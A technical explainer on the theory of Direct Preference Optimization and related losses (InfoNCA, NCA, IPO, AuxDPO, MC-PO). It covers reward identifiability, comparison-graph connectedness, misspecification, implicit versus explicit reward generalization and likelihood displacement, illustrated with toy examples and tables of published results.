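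The other reason is that the proof for NCA works only if β = 1, but the experiments use 0.01 or 0.1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, NCA's ideal implicit rewards for A, B and C would require probabilities that add up to about 126 instead of 1. InfoNCA has no such conflict because C(x) can adjust, so a smaller β only tilts its target more sharply.

DPO is InfoNCA with K = 2 in the limit where α goes to zero. As α shrinks, the better response's weight approaches 1 and the loss becomes −log σ(r_θ(x,y_w) − r_θ(x,y_l)). This limit has no finite solution because r/α grows without bound, but human disagreement can prevent this. If many people compare the same two responses and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the share of votes for each response approaches its weight at α = 1. DPO then has the same minimum as InfoNCA with those weights, whereas a single vote leaves the weights at 1 and 0.

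### How the two losses compared with DPO

Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts. Each prompt has four responses from various language models, each rated by GPT-4. Their DPO baseline paired the top-rated response with a random one of the other three. Two further versions of DPO used all four responses. MT-bench and AlpacaEval test general instruction-following, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column gives the results of a human preference study.

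| Method | Responses used | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| DPO | 2 | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 4 | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

Most of InfoNCA's lead over DPO on MT-bench came from the additional responses. With only two responses per prompt, it scored 7.38. The soft weights probably contributed little, since the default α was 0.01. If the ratings enter the formula unscaled, a rating one point higher multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰⁰, so InfoNCA is effectively DPO extended to four responses.

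When the data contain only pairs, InfoNCA is identical to DPO, so the remaining comparison is between DPO and NCA. The pairwise NCA loss is

−log σ(r_θ(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r_θ(x,y_w)) − ½ log σ(−r_θ(x,y_l))

For a single pair, the NCA loss terms in y_w balance when its implicit reward is log 2. With β = 0.1, that makes the preferred response 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference policy. DPO sets no such target for either response. NCA was meant to keep the preferred response from becoming less likely during training, but the rejected response's implicit reward still has no lower limit.

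Training on UltraInteract, a set of response pairs for reasoning tasks, worked much better with NCA than with DPO. Across eight benchmarks in reasoning, coding and math, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. Nearly three quarters of NCA's lead came from two sets of math word problems. A larger Mixtral model averaged 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA.

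Those 2024 results don't carry over to chat. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on two chat benchmarks with three starting models. NCA scored below DPO in all six tests, by 2 to 13 percentage points. This fits the earlier paper's advice to use NCA for math and coding, where the preferred response is often the right answer.

### When cancelling the constant is harmless

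Take one prompt, and draw a graph with a node for each possible response and an edge between any two responses that people have compared. Suppose that every edge has enough labels to reveal the true preference probability, and that this probability is neither zero nor one. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds are r(y₁) − r(y₂), and DPO's loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards differ by the same amount. Each edge therefore fixes one ratio:

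π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If a path connects two responses, multiplying the ratios along it gives the ratio between their probabilities. In a connected graph, any one probability therefore determines all the others, and the requirement that they sum to one fixes that probability. The tilted distribution satisfies all these equations, so it is the unique minimum. In this case, cancelling Z(x) loses nothing needed to determine the policy.

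If the graph has c separate components, the ratios are still fixed within each component but not between components. The policy can give the components any shares m₁, …, m_c that add up to one, so c − 1 of the shares are free. A response that has never been compared with another is its own component.

In the toy case, comparing only A with B leaves two components, {A, B} and {C}, so the combined probability m of A and B is free to vary. Every policy that gives A, B and C the probabilities 10m/13, 3m/13 and 1 − m fits the comparisons perfectly. The tilted distribution has m = 0.619, but m = 0.001 gives the same loss. Adding comparisons of C with A, which C wins two times in three, fixes π(C)/π(A) at (0.2/0.5) × 2 = 0.8. The A–B comparisons already fix π(B)/π(A) at 0.3. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, π(A) = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.476, which matches the tilted distribution even without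 comparisons of B with C.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give a nearly identical example with three responses, one of which never appears in the data, and find infinitely many optimal policies. They prove that their own loss has a unique optimum if the pairs come from a distribution that covers the same responses as the reference policy. That condition puts an edge between every two responses. Connectedness is a weaker requirement, since a tree connects n responses with only n − 1 edges.

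The same condition appears in the older statistics of rankings. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) reports that estimates for a fixed set of items converge to the truth if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every edge keeps growing. The data determine rewards only up to a common shift, so statisticians add a convention, such as making the rewards sum to zero. In DPO, requiring probabilities to sum to one fixes the shift. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) expresses the connectedness condition through the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records its edges. For a connected graph, this matrix has a single zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to the common shift. A graph with c components has c zero eigenvalues, and normalization fixes only one of the corresponding shifts.

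With finite data, long paths are also a problem. Han and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical network in which every comparison adds conductance, and the leading term of their error bound grows with the square root of the resistance between two responses. If the only path between two responses is a chain of ten edges, each with the same number of labels, the resistance is ten times that of a single such edge, and this term is about three times as large.

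Real preference data are far from connected. If a prompt has n possible responses and people have compared two of them, there are n − 1 components and n − 2 free quantities. For the 40-token texts in the first section, n is about 10¹⁸⁸. Ranking four responses instead of two removes only two free quantities. A network can't vary all these quantities independently, because it shares parameters across responses and prompts. The probabilities it assigns to the uncompared responses then depend on its architecture and on what it learned from other prompts, and the labels for this prompt can't correct them.

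### One label per pair

The graph condition assumes known preference probabilities. A finite number of labels requires a stronger condition, which uses a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each recorded comparison. As Han and colleagues explain, Ford proved in 1957 that a finite and unique Bradley-Terry estimate exists only if one can get from any response to any other by following the arrows. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the same condition applies when the strengths, exp(r), must sum to one.

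If a pair of responses has only one label, one response has won every comparison, so the estimated reward gap is infinite. DPO's loss for a pair with an implicit reward gap of g is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which is 0.313 at g = 1 and 0.0067 at g = 5, and keeps falling as g grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this defeats the KL penalty, because when the reward gap is infinite, the best policy gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Collecting several labels per pair may not help much. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels will still be unanimous 52% of the time.

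In some public datasets, every prompt has one pair of responses and one label. Hu and colleagues show that DPO's minimum on such data doesn't depend on the reference policy, for any β. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) adds that the minima include policies that give nearly all their probability to responses outside the training set and almost none to the preferred responses in it.

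Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to this problem than DPO, although both start from the same labels. In their account, developers regularize RLHF's reward model, which keeps the rewards finite and allows the KL penalty to hold the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with the probability that a response beats a random one from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. This reward can't exceed 1. The resulting loss for one labeled pair is

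L_IPO = [ log( π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) ]²

The IPO loss penalizes a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and the first is always preferred. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 for every β, while IPO's gives it 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

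Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses with one label per pair. The first response beat the other two, and the second beat the third. DPO converged to always giving the first response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. Ford's condition predicts DPO's result because no arrow leads back to the first response. If the third response had beaten the first, the arrows would form a loop, and the best estimate would be finite, with equal rewards for all three.

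IPO gets finite answers because its optimum is a different policy from the tilted distribution. For A, B and C with β = 1 and comparisons drawn from the reference policy, that optimum is 0.505, 0.258 and 0.236, which is much closer to the reference than the tilted distribution is. IPO also doesn't determine the quantities that the comparison graph leaves free. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two compared responses, so its optimum isn't unique when there are too few comparisons, as there almost always are.

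### When the policy can't reach the optimum

Even a connected graph with unlimited labels isn't enough if the network can't represent the tilted distribution. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then settles on the policy that minimizes

Σ n(y,y′) KL( p*(y beats y′) ‖ p_θ(y beats y′) )

The sum runs over pairs of responses, n(y,y′) is the number of times people compared the pair, p* is the true preference probability, and p_θ is the probability the policy implies. If some policy in the family matches every p*, the counts don't matter, because that policy makes every term zero. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors the fitted policy makes.

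Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0. Raising the first response's probability above the third's forces the second's down, although the second is the best of the three. The difference in implicit reward is βθ between the first and third responses, and 2βθ between the first and second. With β = 2, the fitted policy depends on which pair dominates the data:

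| Pair that dominates the data | θ | First (reward 1) | Second (reward 2) | Third (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| First and third | 0.5 | 0.507 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.88 |
| First and second | −0.25 | 0.254 | 0.419 | 0.327 | 1.09 |

If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited and perfectly consistent data. RLHF with the correct rewards can't do this. The reference policy has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy on RLHF's objective must have at least as high an average reward.

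A language model with billions of parameters is far less restricted than a one-parameter policy, but it still has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the mismatch exists, though its size is uncertain. Gopalan and colleagues' modified loss, AuxDPO, adds a free number to the implicit reward of each training response. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty keeps them from changing the solution that RLHF would reach. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The large gain suggests that misspecification matters in practice, although the extra parameters could also help in other ways, such as by fitting noise in the labels.

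Training constraints cause a similar problem. RLHF and DPO have the same unconstrained optimum but measure distance from it differently, so they generally lead to different policies when a constraint excludes that optimum. Hu and colleagues demonstrated this in an example with three responses by adding the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two trained policies were almost identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew.

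When each pair has only one label, DPO's unconstrained optimum ignores the reference policy, so developers rely on early stopping and similar measures to get a sensible model. Those measures break the equivalence with RLHF that justified the loss. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often works well, but conclude that its success can't simply be credited to that equivalence. *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an earlier workshop version of the argument, rederives the loss from a Gaussian estimation problem to give it a justification that still holds under these constraints.

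### Choosing the rejected response

Noise-contrastive estimation requires noise from a known distribution. The rejected responses in preference data usually come from a mixture of language models, and nobody has a formula for the probability of each response. Whether this matters depends on where the labels come from. If people compare the two responses, the chance that one wins depends only on that pair. The source of the responses then affects which edges the graph has and how many labels each edge gets, but not the ratio that an edge determines.

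The distribution of the rejected responses matters if they are treated as noise and the preferred responses as samples from the target. With β = 1, the ranking loss then makes π_θ/π_ref proportional to π*/q, where q is the true noise distribution, so the learned policy matches the target only if q is the reference policy. If the noise in the toy case were uniform over A, B and C, A would get probability 0.667 instead of 0.476.

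Chen, Liu and colleagues adopt this second view and use it to decide which responses to reject. They define a model

p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r_θ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x)

where μ is the distribution that supplies the candidate responses. Fitting this model to a preferred response y₀ by maximum likelihood means minimizing −r_θ(x,y₀) + log Z_θ(x). They estimate Z_θ(x) by averaging exp(r_θ) over y₀ and a few rejected responses. With one rejected response, the result is DPO's loss, apart from a constant. DPO's rejected response therefore serves as a very small sample for estimating a normalizing constant.

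The constant Z_θ(x) normalizes p_θ, which is generally not the policy that developers deploy. The two are the same if β = 1 and the candidates come from the reference policy, but then Z_θ(x) is 1, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

The gradient of log Z_θ(x) is the average gradient of r_θ over responses from p_θ. The most useful rejected responses are therefore ones that p_θ makes likely, and a random choice often misses them. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, finds such responses by running a short chain of random steps from a real data point. The new algorithm, MC-PO, takes one step, picking a candidate with probability proportional to exp(r_θ). As training changes the policy, it also changes which candidates MC-PO is likely to pick.

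The main experiments used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The researchers used the top-ranked response as the preferred one, discarded the second, and treated the other five as candidates for the rejected one. For DPO, they picked among the five at random. The table gives win rates against GPT-4, in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs in parentheses. The last row used the model's own responses instead of Nectar's.

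| Starting model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | MC-PO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.1 (6.8) | 30.9 (0.9) | 42.0 (11.9) | 52.8 (2.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 (2.5) | 35.8 (0.3) | 60.3 (2.1) | 63.8 (0.8) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 (1.0) | 66.9 (0.7) | 75.9 (0.8) | 76.7 (0.2) |

MC-PO has the higher average in every comparison but takes about 30% more training time. The gains are largest for Mistral, though their size is uncertain because DPO's results varied so much between runs. The last row has the smallest relative gains, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety among responses from a single model.

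Other tests also suggest that the choice of rejected response matters. Always picking the candidate with the lowest exp(r_θ) gave worse and more variable results. Using three rejected responses at a time raised MC-PO's score on Arena-Hard from 63.8 to 66.2, but when the responses were chosen at random, the score rose only from 60.3 to 61.2. Ordinary DPO with the preferred response paired with every candidate took four times as long to train and scored 59.6.

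All of these gains come from comparisons among a few responses. MC-PO uses one rejected response at a time and makes two passes through the data, so it compares the preferred response with at most two of the five candidates for each prompt. Even if it used all five, the graph would have one component of six responses, and every other possible response would still be its own component.

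## Which reward can be recovered from comparisons?

If enough people compared every possible response to a prompt, directly or through chains of other responses, the comparisons would determine the tilted distribution, but they would determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to another would change neither people's choices nor the best policy.

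The same holds for any function of the prompt, f(x), added to r(x,y). It subtracts out of every comparison within a prompt. It also multiplies both the weights and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so this factor cancels in the tilted distribution. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't distinguish rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt.

The implicit reward of a perfectly trained policy is r(x,y) − β log Z(x), the only member of this class whose normalizing constant is 1 for every prompt. In the A, B, C case, it is 0.742 lower than the true reward.

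Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note in *From r to Q* (2024) that the average implicit reward over the reference policy's responses is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. In the toy case, this average is −0.118. A negative implicit reward is therefore normal and doesn't mean the response is bad.

### Uses that tolerate the shift

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether this kind of ambiguity matters. A reward is partially identifiable if several reward functions would produce the same data, however much is collected. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all of those reward functions lead to the same result.

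Ranking responses to one prompt passes this test, because f(x) shifts all their scores by the same amount. So does best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. KL-penalized training also passes, because f(x) shifts the objective J by the same amount for every policy. *RMGAP*, a recent benchmark for reward models, scores DPO models by summing log(π_θ/π_ref) over the tokens of a response, leaving out β and the constant. Neither omission affects the order of responses to the same prompt.

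Searching for the response a DPO policy makes most likely is also safe. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximizing reward plus β log π_ref, because the two quantities differ only by a constant for the prompt. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once, raised the win rate by 10–15% with five beams. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

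### Uses that need the constant

We add a second prompt, x₂, with two possible responses, D and E. We assume that the true rewards are comparable across prompts, so that equal rewards mean equal quality, and keep β = 1.

| Prompt | Response | Reference probability | exp(r) | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | A | 0.5 | 2 | 0.693 | −0.049 |
| x₁ | B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −0.742 |
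| x₁ | C | 0.2 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.644 |
| x₂ | D | 0.8 | 0.25 | −1.386 | −0.470 |
| x₂ | E | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.916 |

The constant is 2.1 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. E has the highest implicit reward of all five responses, although A and C are both better. An implicit reward measures a response relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Those answers are usually bad for x₂ but fairly good for x₁, so E gets a higher implicit reward than C.

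A fixed acceptance threshold fails for the same reason. If a response needs a true reward of at least 0.5, only A and C should pass. But any threshold on the implicit reward that lets C through also lets E through. Filtering a dataset by these scores would keep mediocre answers to hard prompts and throw away good answers to easy ones.

We also can't learn from pairwise data whether any of the answers is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, studied this problem for best-of-n, which returns a response even if every candidate is bad. In their experiments, best-of-n returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at n = 32 as at n = 1. Letting annotators reject all the candidates supplies the missing reward level, and a selection method that used this information cut these failures by 70%. That result comes from a movie-review sentiment task, so the size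 of the gain may not carry over to open-ended chat.

Training a separate reward model doesn't remove the ambiguity. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that neural networks trained on such comparisons can approximate the true reward up to an additive constant. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the labels are consistent with a different constant for each prompt. In practice, the network shares parameters across prompts, so it will relate their reward levels in some way, but we can't check from the labels whether that relation is correct.

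### The constant depends on the reference policy and β

The amount that the implicit reward subtracts is β log Z(x), or

V*(x) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)]

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, treat V* as a value function that has to be learned separately, because their method trains on single rated responses and the constant doesn't cancel.

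Changing the reference policy changes the average, Z. Suppose a stronger reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Z rises from 2.1 to 3.3, and C's implicit reward falls from 0.644 to 0.192, although C's text and true reward are unchanged.

Changing β also changes V*, with the reference policy held fixed. As β grows, V* approaches the average reward, which is 0.624 for the original reference policy. As β shrinks toward 0, V* approaches the highest reward, 1.386. At β = 0.5, 1 and 2, V* is 0.852, 0.742 and 0.683, so A's implicit reward is −0.159, −0.049 and 0.010. A should therefore become less likely at β = 0.5 and 1, and slightly more likely at β = 2.

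Scores from two DPO models with different reference policies or different β are therefore not on the same scale, even if both models learned the reward perfectly. Subtracting a single number won't fix this, because the difference varies by prompt.

### Which comparisons would reveal more

The ambiguity depends on what people compare. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. If people compare complete episodes, including ones that begin in different states, their comparisons determine each episode's total reward up to one constant shared by all starting states. In a language model, the starting state is the prompt. Preference datasets compare responses to the same prompt, so they leave one free constant per prompt instead of one overall.

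Comparisons across prompts would help because if people compared C with E often enough, their choices would reveal the true gap of 1.386 and so determine the two prompts' reward levels relative to each other. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt and argue that comparing across prompts can give better reward models. Standard DPO can't use these comparisons because β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂) would remain in the loss. People may also find it hard to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a proof.

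Skalse and colleagues also consider comparisons between fragments of episodes, including empty ones. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. An empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so comparing another fragment with it fixes the reward's level, much as the option to reject every candidate does.

### Rewards for single tokens

A response is a series of tokens, and one might want to know which of them earned the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO at this level. Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far, a the next token, and s′ the text after adding it. V*(s) is the highest expected future reward from s, after subtracting the KL penalty. At the prompt, it equals β log Z(x). For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of one token is

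β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

When we add these up over a whole response, each intermediate V* cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so the sum is the total reward minus β log Z(x), as before.

The ambiguity is larger for tokens than for whole responses because each partial text s has a number Φ(s) that we can choose freely. As long as Φ is zero at the end of a response, we can add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward, where s and s′ are the text before and after the token. This change, called potential shaping, affects neither the optimal policy nor any comparison between responses to the same prompt.

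Suppose that A and B begin with the same token, C begins with another, and all the true reward comes with the last token. The shared first token has a true reward of zero, but its implicit reward is negative, at −0.256, because choosing it rules out C. The second token adds 0.208 for A and −0.486 for B, which gives the usual totals of −0.049 and −0.742 after rounding.

Token scores can still be useful for finding mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The trained model's token scores picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The example is qualitative, and Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. It suggests that DPO can locate errors from labels on whole responses. But the scores measure how a token changes the prospects for the whole response,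 so they needn't match how people would judge the token itself.

### The scale is uncertain too

So far, the amount of noise in people's choices has been known. The standard Bradley-Terry formula fixes it at 1. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, allow it to vary by prompt:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( (r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / λ(x) )

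People's choices come closer to a coin flip as the noise scale λ(x) grows. Multiplying both λ(x) and all the rewards for prompt x by 10 leaves every probability the same. Choices therefore identify only the reward gap divided by the noise scale. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, it may be slightly better and easy to judge, or much better and hard to judge.

This affects what β means. At the minimum of DPO's loss, the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) differs between two responses by

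(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / (λ(x) β)

The result is the tilted distribution for the true reward with a KL coefficient of λ(x)β instead of β. Developers choose β but don't know λ(x), and they can't recover λ(x) or the effective coefficient λ(x)β from the comparisons alone.

In the earlier example with A, B and C, a noise scale of 2 means people prefer A to B 58.6% of the time instead of 66.7%. With β = 1, DPO then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.503, 0.213 and 0.284, so A becomes slightly more likely instead of falling to 0.476.

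Ranking and best-of-n aren't affected, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order. KL-penalized training is affected, although the per-prompt shift doesn't change its result. If the noise scale is the same for every prompt, developers can compensate by trying several values of β and judging the results, but if it is larger for vague prompts than for clear ones, no single β is right for both.

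Skalse and colleagues show that we can recover only the order of the responses from perfectly consistent choices, but can also recover how far apart they are from noisy ones, provided that we know exactly how the noise behaves. They stress that the result depends heavily on this assumption. Real annotators have no reason to follow the logistic formula exactly, so an estimated gap partly depends on the choice of formula.

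Ratings of how strongly people prefer a response could help. Khorasani and colleagues convert such ratings into margins m, in units of reward, and study the scores (reward gap − m)/λ. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the unknown rewards and leaves −1/λ, so λ can be identified. If the last margin were 2, the margins would cancel too, leaving 0 for any λ. In general, λ can't be identified if each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. This is always possible with a single comparison, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses.

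The theorem also assumes that the scores are known, but in practice they have to be estimated. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit one network that predicts the scale from features of the prompt, and they don't claim that it recovers the annotators' true noise. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their best method beat DPO in 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model. That method also used margins and corrected for response length, so the learned scale may account for only part of the improvement.

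### Do implicit rewards generalize as well as explicit ones?

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs one number for the whole response. It can train on the same pairs as DPO, with the same logistic loss. In theory both can learn the same differences in reward, but they don't generalize equally well.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

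Even a 3% gap mattered when the reward models labeled data for further training. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO-trained model with a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After two more rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, the win rate was 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent. UltraFeedback is a chat dataset, and RewardMATH consists of math problems.

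| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | A different math dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

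The implicit model is sometimes better. After training on chat, it scored about ten points higher on math and code, which Lin and colleagues didn't test. The two studies disagree about new examples from the training dataset, where Razin and colleagues found a large gap for chat. They used different models and training settings, so it's hard to say how big the gap usually is.

The missing constant can't explain these results. Accuracy compares two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels in the test as it does in training. Adding any function of the prompt f(x) to either model's scores would leave every number in the table unchanged, so high accuracy is not evidence that scores are comparable across prompts. Razin and colleagues also tried an implicit reward without the reference policy, and the gap remained.

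Another theory is that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit model identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct one. They also prove that an implicit reward can separate all correct responses from all incorrect ones by a margin δ while the total probability of the correct ones grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), so a probability that was tiny before training can stay tiny.

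Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response. Two responses that mean the same thing tend to have similar representations, so training on one moves the score of the other in the same direction. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, and tokens compete for probability in the same context, so making "yes" more likely can make "sure" less likely even though they mean the same thing.

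In the simplest case, each response is one token and training changes only the network's last layer. Each DPO update then changes the output weights of only the two tokens it compares. If two tokens never appear in training, the difference between their implicit rewards never changes, so the model's accuracy in ranking them stays at 50% however long it trains. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly, because it applies the same linear layer to every response.

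With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on statements paired with handwritten responses that agreed or disagreed, always labeling agreement as better. Both had perfect accuracy on the original responses, but on paraphrases of them the explicit models stayed perfect while the implicit models fell to about 2%. Training had raised the implicit models' scores for the original agreeing responses, but these models nearly always scored paraphrased agreement below paraphrased disagreement.

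## Why can a preferred response become less likely while the loss improves?

DPO's loss falls whenever the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's rises, even if both responses become less likely. If the preferred response becomes ten times less likely and the rejected response a thousand times less likely, the ratio grows a hundredfold and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

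Adding the same amount to the log-probabilities of both compared responses leaves the loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses in a training run that lowers the loss. Underdetermination permits displacement but doesn't cause it, so something else must push the probability down.

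### Three policies with the same loss

In the toy case with only A–B comparisons, minimizing the DPO loss fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's at 10:3 but doesn't determine their total, m. The last column gives J, the average reward minus the KL penalty.

| Total m | A | B | C | DPO loss | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.615 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| 0.619 | 0.476 | 0.143 | 0.381 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
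| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.900 | 0.637 | 0.150 |

The second row is the tilted distribution. The first row keeps the total probability that A and B had under the reference policy. This choice doesn't recover the optimum, although it looks cautious. The right total depends on C's reward, which can't be inferred from the A–B comparisons. A starts at 0.5, so it becomes less likely in any solution with m below 0.65.

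### Why the loss doesn't restore lost probability

Write g for the gap between the two implicit rewards. For one labeled pair, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−g) [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

The factor σ(−g) is the policy's estimate of the chance that the rejected response would win. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at g = 1 and 0.0067 at g = 5. It depends only on the gap g, so at g = 5 the update is equally weak whether the preferred response has kept its original probability or lost 99.9% of it.

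Guo and colleagues point out that the probability of both responses can fall a long way, because after the earlier stages of training the model gives them far more probability than it gives to meaningless strings. Further training tends to erode what a network has learned, and once the gap between the two responses is large, restoring their probability barely lowers the loss.

### Shared parameters push the preferred response down

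In the simplest kind of policy, A wouldn't fall at all. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the policy exponentiates and normalizes the scores. Training on A over B raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and doesn't touch C's. A formula in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the resulting change in each probability as proportional to

pᵢ (wᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ)

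where wᵢ is the push on response i's score. A has the largest push, so it always rises. Starting from the reference policy, training would end with 0.632 for A, 0.190 for B and 0.179 for C. If a response wins the only comparison it appears in and still becomes less likely, the cause must be that responses share parameters, as they do in any real network.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out when sharing has this effect. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let d = βσ(−g). For a very small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

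preferred: d (‖s_w‖² − ⟨s_w, s_l⟩)

rejected: d (⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_l‖²)

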